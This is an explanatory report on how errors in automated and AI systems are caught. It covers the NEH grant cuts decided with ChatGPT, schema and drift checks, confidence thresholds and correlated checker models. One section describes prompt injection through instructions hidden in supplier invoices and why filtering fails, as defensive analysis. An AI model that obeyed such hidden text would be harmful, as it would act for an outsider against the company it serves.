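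A model can also run correctly on correct data and predict the wrong quantity. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs, which the health systems used as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model ranked them as needing less help.

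An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this error, because it compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the model predicted costs well. The error became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. People inspecting past decisions therefore have to check them against the outcome the organisation cares about, and data on that outcome is often harder to obtain than what the organisation has on file.

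In 2025, US officials made a more basic version of this mistake when they asked a language model a question without defining the main term. In early April, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose the grants.

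NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to other subjects that the new administration opposed. A DOGE official then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet descriptions of grants that staff had rated "not applicable". The official asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" and required an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no. The official did not define DEI and admitted being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

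ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* gives another example, an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

Checking the form of these answers would have shown very little. The plastics answer began with "Yes", as required, but ran to nearly 180 characters, so nobody was enforcing even the length limit. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff ratings already in the spreadsheet would have been a much better check. Staff had rated these grants "not applicable", and that disagreement was a good reason to open the applications, but the officials testified that they did not consult them. SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected* quotes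 the judge's finding that there was no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

It is hard to say how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, because nobody could make an answer key or measure an error rate without a definition of DEI. The answer about plastics is wrong on any ordinary meaning of the term. A yes is harder to fault for the grant that supported a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, since the question was whether the project related "at all" to DEI.

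The case is weaker evidence that the model itself did harm. McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that the DOGE officials had no authority to make them. The decision was not based on ChatGPT's accuracy. NEH's acting chairman had also testified to wanting "a clean slate", so a more accurate classifier might have saved few grants. This court did hold the government responsible for the model's output. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and the judge replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". The ruling came 13 months after the terminations and relied heavily on spreadsheets and sworn testimony obtained through the lawsuit.

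### Reviews that were missing or powerless

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small manufacturer in Michigan, used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records for its drugs. US rules require a drug maker's quality unit to review such documents. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, cites the company for failing to carry out this review.

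FDA investigators visited in October 2025 and found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. The letter does not state how long the company had used the agents or how many people had bought its products. By the time of the letter, the company had stopped production, but some of its drugs were still on the market.

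This is modest evidence about AI. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would have failed the inspection anyway. The FDA doesn't identify a false statement in any of the AI-written documents in its letter. The letter also wasn't the first FDA warning letter to involve AI. *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that earlier letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device.

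The letter is more useful as an example of an error of omission. FDA says that if the company resumes production, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. That person could read every page closely and still not notice that process validation was missing, unless they already knew the rules or worked from a list of what the law requires.

Australia's aged-care system has the opposite problem, because qualified people see the results but can't change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the digital tool used in aged-care assessments and found that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors cannot replace an automated result in the tool even when they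 judge it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Until then, counting such assessments as "human-reviewed" would be misleading.

### Causes and checks compared

The table covers the cases in which a particular decision or document went wrong. Where no inquiry recorded the result of a check, the third column gives a check that would have passed. The remedies in the last column are judgements made with hindsight, and they would have been less obvious to the people running the system.

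| Case | Cause | Check that passed or would have passed | Check that would probably have caught the error (judgement in hindsight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS and Robodebt (no machine learning) | A rule treated average income as actual income in each period | Recalculating the result from the rule | Comparing a few accusations with payslips for the weeks in question |
| UK child benefit (no sign of machine learning) | Data wrongly showed that families had emigrated | Confirming that the decision matched the data held | Keeping the comparison with payroll tax records |
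| OXREC | The program swapped two formulas and used a wrong weight | Validation of the formula before launch | Working out one score per type of person from the published study |
| Equifax (fault in ordinary software) | A software change altered the inputs to scores | Review of the scoring model, which was not at fault | Scoring the same consumers before and after the change |
| US health-risk model | The model predicted cost, which the users took for need | Comparing predicted with actual costs | Comparing scores with patients' health, separately for each group |
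| NEH grants | Officials asked about "DEI" without defining it and did not read the applications | Confirming that each answer began with yes or no | Writing a definition, then reading the application wherever ChatGPT and staff disagreed |
| Purolea | Nobody reviewed documents written by AI agents | None, because the required review did not happen | Comparing the documents with a list of legal requirements |

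## Which errors can input checks catch?

An input check is a test that data must pass before it reaches a model or fixed rule. One example is the payroll comparison that HMRC dropped from its child benefit checks. An error caught here does little harm because nobody has acted on it yet.

How much an organisation can check before the AI runs depends on the form of the data. The filter company's document reader receives a PDF. Before the reader processes it, the application can check only whether the file opens, whether the scan is sharp enough to read, and whether it comes from a known sender. Checks on the extracted fields, such as whether the total is plausible, can run only after the reader has finished, so they test its output.

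Input checks can cover far more when a model works from a table. Suppose the company also has a model that estimates accruals at month-end, meaning what the company owes for goods and services that suppliers have not yet billed. The model works from a table of past invoices, with columns for supplier, date, currency, quantity, unit price and total.

### From single fields to whole batches

The weakest checks test one field at a time to see whether it is present, of the right type and within a permitted range. They catch a missing date or a quantity entered as "forty", but they miss any wrong value within the range. If a supplier's system starts exporting cents instead of dollars, a $1,200 invoice arrives as 120,000 and still passes a check with a $1 million limit. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, which describes a checking tool from Amazon, warns that accidental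 changes of scale are hard to detect. Default values are also hard to detect, because if software fills every blank quantity with a 1, the field is present, numeric and in range.

Checking that fields agree with each other is stronger, because a wrong value passes only if it is consistent with the other fields. Forty filters at $30 each should total $1,200, so a total of 120,000 fails. But if the export converted both the unit price and the total to cents, the row contains 40, 3,000 and 120,000, and it passes the check.

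A reference lookup would catch even this error, since the purchase order still has a price of $30. Lookups compare a value with a record held somewhere else, and they are less reliable the less independent that record is of the value. Finding a supplier in the approved list proves only that the supplier exists, so an invoice filed under another approved supplier with a similar name would pass.

Checks for duplicates and completeness apply to a whole batch. Software can easily find an exact duplicate by comparing supplier and invoice numbers or, for PDFs, checksums. But a second scan of the same page has a different checksum, so the application can't detect that duplicate until the reader has extracted the invoice number.

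Checking that a batch is complete requires a row count from the sender. If the purchasing system reports sending 4,760 rows and 4,700 arrive, 60 are missing. Without that count, the smaller batch looks like the result of fewer purchases that day. COSO describes an operations team that combined data from several freight carriers. When one carrier changed the structure of its data, fuel surcharges disappeared from the team's cost reports. The team then added a nightly routine that compares the fields it receives with those it expects. This will catch a missing column, but not one that arrives with last month's figures.

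### How a schema is made, kept and enforced

Engineers collect such rules in a schema, a machine-readable description of valid data. Writing a schema by hand is slow for a table with hundreds of columns, and Google's engineers developed much of the current method to avoid that work. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in input data can cancel any gain from a better algorithm, so the data deserve as much care as the algorithm.

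The method starts with a program that records how often each column in a sample of the training data is filled, what type of data it holds and which values occur. The program then uses this information to draft a schema, which might require currency to be always present and to be either USD or CAD. An engineer corrects the draft, perhaps adding EUR because the company has just signed a German supplier. The team stores the schema alongside the program code in a version-control system, which keeps the author, date and reason for each change.

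From then on, software tests every new batch against the schema and reports any mismatch. Someone has to decide whether the data are wrong and the team should repair the source, or the business has changed and the team should update the schema. This decision is a weak point because the quickest way to silence an alert is to add the flagged value to the permitted list, and the check will then pass that value every time. The same schema covers training data and live data, with exceptions for columns that only one should contain, such as the correct answers.

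Open-source tools such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, Amazon's Deequ and Great Expectations have made schema validation ordinary practice, and the large cloud providers sell versions of it. But *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes work at Meta, calls it "necessary but not sufficient", because most machine-learning pipelines use some form of it and still suffer many data corruptions. Meta's engineers instead compared a summary of each new batch with summaries of earlier batches to separate real anomalies from expected ones.

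A deeper weakness of a schema inferred from data alone is that the sample doesn't show what the data are for. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates this with a fictitious travel company that runs Deequ on its bookings. Deequ's automatic rules reject a batch for containing the country value "GER" and a rare guest category, both of which the company's programs can handle. The rules also pass a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, which crashes the program that emails discounts to customers with completed bookings.

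PrismaDV has a language model read the program that will use the data and infer what that program assumes. Its developers tested it by building 60 small data-processing programs and damaging five public datasets in 25 ways each, which gave 1,500 pairs of a program and a damaged batch of data. The damage caused a crash or broke an assumption in 673 pairs and did not affect the program in the other 827.

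| Tool | Harmless batches stopped (of 827) | Harmful batches let through (of 673) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ, automatic rules | 693 | 113 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 217 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

Reading the program clearly helps, but the version with the fewest false alarms still let through 45% of the harmful batches. The damage was artificial, language models helped to write the test programs, and the people who built the benchmark also built the winning system, so the rates in a real company could be quite different. A company would still face a trade-off between false alarms and misses, and would have to decide whether a clerk's time or a wrong payment costs it more.

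Rules drafted by language models also need editing. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes filters that remove contradictory, trivial and far too narrow rules, such as one requiring a latitude between 40.71271 and 40.71279. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents an interactive version of PrismaDV that makes editing easier by showing each rule beside the lines of code it came from.

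### Comparing live data with training data

A batch can satisfy its schema and still differ from the data the model learned from. Sometimes the cause is a bug in one of the separate programs that prepare the training data and the live data. A team at Google found that a text field used lower case in live data and mixed case in training data. The model's quality measurably improved after the team made the two match.

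In other cases the business itself has changed. Lenders have long watched for this, because they may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults and want a warning sooner. Their usual measure is the population stability index, which compares how records fall into groups now with how they did when the developers built the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

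The expected share is a group's share in the original data, and the actual share is its share today. If a group's share grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the index, so a fall in one group's share can't cancel out a rise in another's.

Suppose the filter company's 100,000 monthly invoices come in three layouts, A, B and C, and the reader has trouble with layout C. Over a year, some suppliers switch from A to C.

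| Layout | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index | Error rate | Faulty invoices before | Faulty invoices now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 | 0.5% | 250 | 200 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.5% | 150 | 150 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 | 8% | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | | 2,000 | 2,750 |

The credit-scoring author Edward Lewis gave a rule of thumb in which an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The company's index of 0.063 would not trigger an alert, although its error rate has risen from 2.0% to 2.75%, which adds 750 faulty invoices a month. If suppliers kept moving from A to C, the index would not reach 0.1 until C had about a third of the invoices and monthly errors had risen to roughly 2,950.

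The index can also raise a false alarm. If layouts A and B exchanged shares, so that A had 30% and B had 50%, the index would rise to 0.20. The number of errors would not change, because the reader handles both layouts equally well.

Both results are consistent with the formula, which contains no error rates. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explicitly leaves aside how a detected change affects the model's predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the same trade-off for the whole family of methods, which don't need the right answers but may find shifts that don't affect performance. To address this, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose monitoring how much predictive models disagree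 with one another on new data. They report few false alarms for harmless shifts on standard benchmarks and hospital data, but still describe knowing when to retrain without the right answers as an open challenge.

Other measures of the same change in layouts give very different impressions. The overlap between the old and new mixes is 90%, a measure du Pisanie and colleagues recommend because managers can understand it. Google Cloud's `ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW` function by default takes the largest change in any category's share, here 0.10, and alerts at 0.3. At that threshold, it would not alert until layout C made up half of all invoices and the error rate had passed 4%. A measure of relative change would make the shift look largest, since layout C has grown by half, but it would give the same result if an obscure layout went from 10 invoices to 15.

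The usual thresholds also don't adjust for the number of records, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an index of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of records. For three layouts and 100,000 invoices, that is 0.00002, so an index of 0.063 can't be due to chance, even though it falls below the 0.1 threshold. For ten groups and 50 records, it is about 0.18, so the index will exceed 0.1 on most days even when nothing has changed.

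Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging set of records for 30 simulated days, using ten groups for each feature and an alarm level of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. It did so on about 12 days with 150 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. A company that computed the index separately for each small supplier would soon start ignoring it because of the false alarms.

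The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size and detected up to 90% of the days with real drift. Singh used one dataset and shifted only one feature, people's ages, so the results are limited evidence for choosing a test. Singh also credits a statistical correction with far fewer false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it.

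In large batches, the test has the opposite problem: it flags changes too small to matter to a lender. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test firmly rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

The filter company can do better if it already knows the error rate for each layout. It can multiply each rate by that layout's new share of invoices and add the results to get an overall error rate of 2.75%, without having anyone read another invoice. That estimate is good only while the rate for each layout stays the same, and confirming this requires checking a sample of invoices against the right answers. Monitoring inputs is still useful as an early warning, and a draft EU rule would require it for medicine manufacturers.

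### Single inputs unlike any in training

Comparing whole batches doesn't help with the first invoice in a layout the system has never encountered, and a new layout can greatly reduce accuracy. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite an earlier study in which a conventional classifier reached 91.86% precision on layouts it had seen in training and 67.20% on new ones. The language models they tested scored between 91.5% and 95.2% on layouts unlike the examples in the models' instructions. The test invoices were synthetic, and one of the two models was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. Still, Gómez and Sánchez found that layout affected how hard an invoice was to read more than any other factor did.

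A test that flags individual inputs unlike the training data would therefore be useful. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and have proposed many methods, most of which use the model itself to judge the input. Some measure how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training examples. Others treat low confidence in the model's prediction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

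Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach is reliable and that small fixes will not help. A model learns only the features it needs for its task. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance measure to pick out pictures of dogs. The measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two largely overlapped in its internal representation.

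Confidence fails for a related reason. A classifier can give two labels similar scores for an ordinary picture, and it can give a high score to a label for an object that was not in its training data. Larger models, more data, and training on deliberately strange examples did not remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do reasonably well on some benchmarks, and most of their evidence concerns images. But the argument seems to apply to invoices too. An invoice reader trained to find discounts in familiar phrases has not been trained to recognize when a phrase is unfamiliar, and it may return "no discount" with high confidence.

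A simpler check is to keep a list of the layouts on which the company has tested the reader, use separate software to identify each invoice's layout, and send any invoice whose layout isn't on the list to a clerk. COSO's procurement team did something similar after a new template caused its missed discounts. It began to flag new template types automatically and set aside a day each quarter to recheck extraction for all active suppliers. This kind of check can still miss errors if the separate software misidentifies a layout, or if a supplier changes the wording of its terms without changing the layout.

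### Changed meanings and missing data

Some errors get past all these checks because a record can be complete, well formed, consistent and typical even after its meaning has changed.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending. A credit model treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then enters the market and looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to everyone's record. Each enquiry really happened, but the same count no longer indicates the same risk. The stability index would probably jump, but the bank could not tell from it whether its customers had become riskier or the count had become less informative about risk.

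Input checks are even less help when the inputs don't change at all. If inflation rises, people with the same income and number of credit cards may become less able to repay. The index stays near zero because the customers' inputs haven't changed, so the bank doesn't find out until they miss payments.

Data that never arrives is harder still to catch, because record checks run only on records that arrive. In COSO's illustrative case "The Vanishing Accrual", a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing and the model stopped recording the monthly cost. If this happened to the filter company's accrual model, the supplier's last monthly invoice and first quarterly invoice would both be valid, and there would be no row to reject in the two months between them. If the supplier were one of several thousand, its absence would barely change the size of the batch or the mix of layouts. The purchasing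 system's count would also match the records received, because the system sent none for that supplier.

To notice the gap, someone has to supply an expectation from outside the data, such as a contract that commits the company to a monthly service. After the omission, COSO's team introduced alerts for changes in billing patterns, had a controller review the accrual logic at each month-end close, and set variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation when exceeded. An alert on billing patterns lets a program detect a missing invoice, but it can't determine why the invoice is missing. The supplier may be late, may have changed its billing, or may have stopped supplying anything. Each case needs a different accrual, so a person has to call the supplier or read the contract to find out which one applies.

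### Instructions hidden in text

Free text is the hardest input to check. A schema can limit its length and character set, but it cannot set a permitted range for a sentence as it can for a number. When a language model reads the text, the text can also change what the model does.

Software developers have faced a version of this problem before. In an attack called SQL injection, an outsider types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written application runs it. The remedy is for the application to send its own command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never treats anything typed in the surname field as a command. The attack peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

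A language model has no such separation. It receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of text and predicts what should come next. If a supplier hides a sentence addressed to the model in the PDF, the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

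Filtering the text offers limited protection. A filter that blocks known hostile phrases misses reworded versions, and there are too many possible rewordings to list. A company also can't refuse every invoice that contains an instruction, because honest invoices routinely ask the recipient to pay within ten days, quote a reference or send queries to a particular address. Developers can mark the outside text as data, or train the model to give the company's instructions priority. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder but advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop them.

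The NCSC post therefore puts more weight on limiting what the model may do, using ordinary software that doesn't follow instructions in the text. It repeats a rule from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The filter company would not let a supplier change bank details in its accounting system or approve a payment, so a model reading that supplier's invoices shouldn't be able to do so either. The model should return only the invoice fields, and the application should apply its usual checks to whatever the model returns or tries to do.

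Hostile text could then still produce a false field, such as a missing discount or a wrong account code. The three-way match and the approval limit would restrict the loss, much as they would for an accidental misreading. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the NCSC post suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

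## Which errors can output checks catch?

An output check is a test that a model's output must pass before the application acts on it. In the invoice example, the application can check the fields from the document reader against one another, the page and other records before it posts or pays anything.

### The form of the output

The application needs the reader's answer as named fields, usually in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A schema can describe the required form, as it does for input data. If the reader is a language model, developers can also enforce the schema while the model is writing. The model produces its answer in small pieces of text and gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software rules out any piece that would break the schema. This method, called constrained decoding, almost guarantees that the application can read the answer.

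An answer can fit its schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. About 99% of its answers fitted the schema and about 80% of its individual values were exactly right, but only 47% of its answers were right in every value. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American", and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. A company might therefore get better results, but it couldn't tell whether its values were right from the share of answers that fitted the schema.

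Enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy. In tests on small language models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared a schema that the software enforced with one that the prompt only described. Every output was valid either way, but enforcement reduced accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. In another experiment, 26.8% of answers were correct when the schema had room only for the answer, and delaying the constraint raised this to 40.7%. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement made no difference to accuracy for Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid output.

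A schema can also cause errors by requiring a value for every field. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes how a model then tends to invent values for fields that are absent or unclear. Allowing "not found" as an answer makes this less likely. It doesn't help with the filter company's missed discount, because "no discount" is the correct value for many invoices.

### Business rules and independent totals

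Business rules test whether the values make sense, such as whether the due date falls on or after the invoice date. These rules work best where the document contains redundant information. For example, an international bank account number includes two check digits calculated from the rest, so a random wrong number has only about a 1 in 97 chance of passing. A discount or an order number has no check digits, so a wrong one can look valid.

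*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested output checks at the Singaporean bank OCBC, using two fairly small models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Rules on format, check digits and arithmetic did little to improve error detection, because the wrong values were well formed and the documents contained no numbers with check digits. The researchers expect such rules to be more useful on documents that contain check digits.

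A limit, by contrast, restricts the size of an error without detecting it. The filter company's $5,000 approval limit would let through a $1,200 invoice misread as $2,100, but not one misread as $12,000.

Reconciliation compares the sum of many outputs with a total from another source. The company could add up everything it recorded for a supplier in a month and compare the result with the supplier's statement. This would reveal a missing or duplicated invoice even if every recorded invoice looked fine.

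Reconciling totals can miss errors small enough to fall within the tolerance. A missed $24 discount on each of the 2,000 faulty invoices would add up to only 0.04% of monthly purchases, so a company that investigated only differences above 0.1% would ignore it. The supplier's statement wouldn't help, because it lists the invoices at full price. Reconciling totals also misses wrong account codes, which move a cost from one account to another without changing the sum. And if the comparison total comes from the same reader, one misreading can affect both totals.

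Reconciliations can raise false alarms too. In an example from COSO, a shared services centre used generative AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. Someone had set a currency conversion wrongly, so the system flagged multiple matches as exceptions and the month-end close took two days longer. The centre then started checking its exchange rates automatically every morning.

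### Comparing a value with its source

The application can also check each extracted value against the source document. It has the AI model report where it found the value, and ordinary software then looks for the value there. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives an example with illustrative weights, in which the extracted total is €1,234.56. The value scores 0.30 for appearing word for word in the document, 0.40 for following the label "Total Due:", 0.15 for being a valid amount of money and 0.15 for lying in a plausible range. These scores add up to 1.00, so the value passes.

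It makes sense to give the label the most weight, because a value's presence on the page is weak evidence that it is correct. When Jin, Wang and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-27B on real invoices, software found about 85% of the extracted values on the page, but only 52% were correct, so at least about two in five of the found values were wrong. The study matched names and addresses strictly, so it counted some values as wrong that a clerk would accept. But it also found real errors, such as its other model mistaking a printing date for the issue date and a sender for the customer.

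Checking an AI's answer against its source works least well for omissions. Software can search the page for an answer like "2% within ten days", but if the AI returns "no discount", there is no passage to find, and confirming the answer means reading the whole page again.

Summaries and memos are harder to check than invoice fields because their claims usually paraphrase the source, so a search for the exact words fails. COSO advises companies to require citations for all material outputs in forecasting and analysis. A person or another model then has to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. A genuine passage can still mislead, like the old customer contract behind the faulty cash-flow scenarios that COSO describes.

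### Confidence thresholds

None of these checks reliably catches a plausible but wrong value, so companies also use the model's confidence score. The score should be calibrated for a threshold on it to be meaningful, which means that each score should match how often outputs with that score are correct. For example, 90% of invoices scored 0.9 should be correct.

Besides being calibrated, a confidence score must rank right outputs above wrong ones. If the invoice reader gave every invoice a score of 0.98, the score would be perfectly calibrated, since 98% of the invoices are right, but it would not help anyone choose which invoices to check. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

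Suppose the filter company has a score that is good in both respects. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Invoices paid automatically | Errors among them | Error rate | Invoices sent to clerks | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 95,000 | 950 | 1.0% | 5,000 | 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 70,000 | 210 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 1,790 |

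At a threshold of 0.90, about one in five of the invoices sent to clerks contains an error. Raising the threshold to 0.99 sends them another 25,000 invoices that contain only 740 errors, or about one in 34. The remaining 210 errors have high scores, and catching all of them could mean sending nearly every invoice to clerks.

Jin, Wang and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real invoices. Their best system could approve 66.5% of fields automatically if a company accepted errors in up to 20% of them. That share fell to 49.4% at a 10% limit and 28.1% at a 5% limit. Even the 5% limit is far too loose for the filter company. If each of ten fields had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of invoices would contain an error. Nearly half of the models' fields were wrong under strict matching, so a more accurate model should do better.

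Their system combined signals such as the legibility of the print, the usual position of the field in similar layouts, and agreement with a second model, instead of relying on the models' own confidence. A statistical procedure used invoices with known answers to set the approval threshold so that errors among the approved fields stayed below the limit. This guarantee depends on future invoices resembling those used to set the threshold.

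The models' stated confidence performed much worse. At the 10% limit, a threshold on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers cleared at most 7% of fields on any of the three sets of documents. Kumar obtained similar results with GPT-4o, an older model, on another sample of invoice fields:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.692 |
| Average probability of the pieces of text in the answer | 0.705 |
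| Agreement among five repeated answers | 0.744 |
| Combination of document, layout and model signals | 0.928 |

Both papers offer reasons for the poor results. A model that reads an illegible smudge as a particular number may give that number a high probability. Asking the model again exposes errors that vary between attempts, but a systematic misreading recurs every time, which makes the model appear certain. Kumar's test set had only 267 fields, so small differences between the signals mean little.

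A company can correct a score's calibration by comparing past scores with how often the outputs were right and adjusting the scores to match. A score of 0.95 might become 0.85, for example. This makes it easier to choose a threshold, but the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. In Kumar's test, the adjustment cut the average gap between scores and actual accuracy from 0.199 to 0.034, but the AUC, which measures that separation, barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926.

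Models also differ greatly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

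Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the other model that Jin, Wang and colleagues used to read invoices, did worst with 0.367. A quarter of the questions required special access to the facts, so the scores don't apply to invoices. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a newer model states its confidence more accurately.

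*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence hardly reflected it. Developers may be able to close that gap through training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks after models were trained on confidence targets derived from their own repeated attempts. Customers of a hosted model usually can't read its internal activity, so for now they have to test the confidence scores they get.

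In COSO's example of automatic posting, an agent reconciles accounts and posts a match only if its confidence exceeds a "validated threshold" and the match triggers no policy exceptions. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to decide. To validate the threshold, someone has to measure how often matches above it are wrong, even if the setting comes from a vendor's manual.

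COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. In the invented figures above, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 would remove 25,000 invoices from the clerks' queue and more than quadruple the number of errors paid automatically.

### A second model as checker

A company can also have a second model check the first one's work. Suppose the first model makes errors on 2,000 of 100,000 invoices, and the checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It stops 1,600 faulty invoices and misses 400, but it also raises 4,900 false alarms. Only 1,600 of its 6,500 flags are right, or about one in four.

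The false alarms outnumber the errors because good invoices are much more common than bad ones. The error rate among the invoices that pass still falls from 2% to about 0.4%, so the checker may well be worth having, provided the people who receive the flags don't start dismissing them.

A second checker with the same rates would probably catch fewer than 80% of the remaining 400 errors, because errors that got past the first checker are likely to be hard for any similar model to spot. If the two checkers erred independently, the second would leave only 80 errors. But suppose 300 of the original 2,000 errors involve an unusual phrase that every checker of this type misreads just as the reader did. The first checker still catches 1,600 errors, all from the other 1,700, so its overall rate is the same 80%, but the second checker would miss all 300.

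| Similar checkers used | Errors left if they err independently | Errors left if they share 300 blind spots | False alarms if these are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 80 | 306 | 9,555 |
| 3 | 16 | 300 | 13,977 |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives the general formula for the share of errors that survive k checks. If α is the chance that a checker passes a particular error, that share is the average of αᵏ over all the errors. People who assume the checks are independent instead average α first and then raise the result to the power k, which never gives a higher figure. The two figures are equal only if there is a single check or if every error is equally hard to catch. A company therefore can't work out how many errors will get past three checkers from the measured performance of one.

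Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem.

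Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Han also cites a finding that nine judge models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

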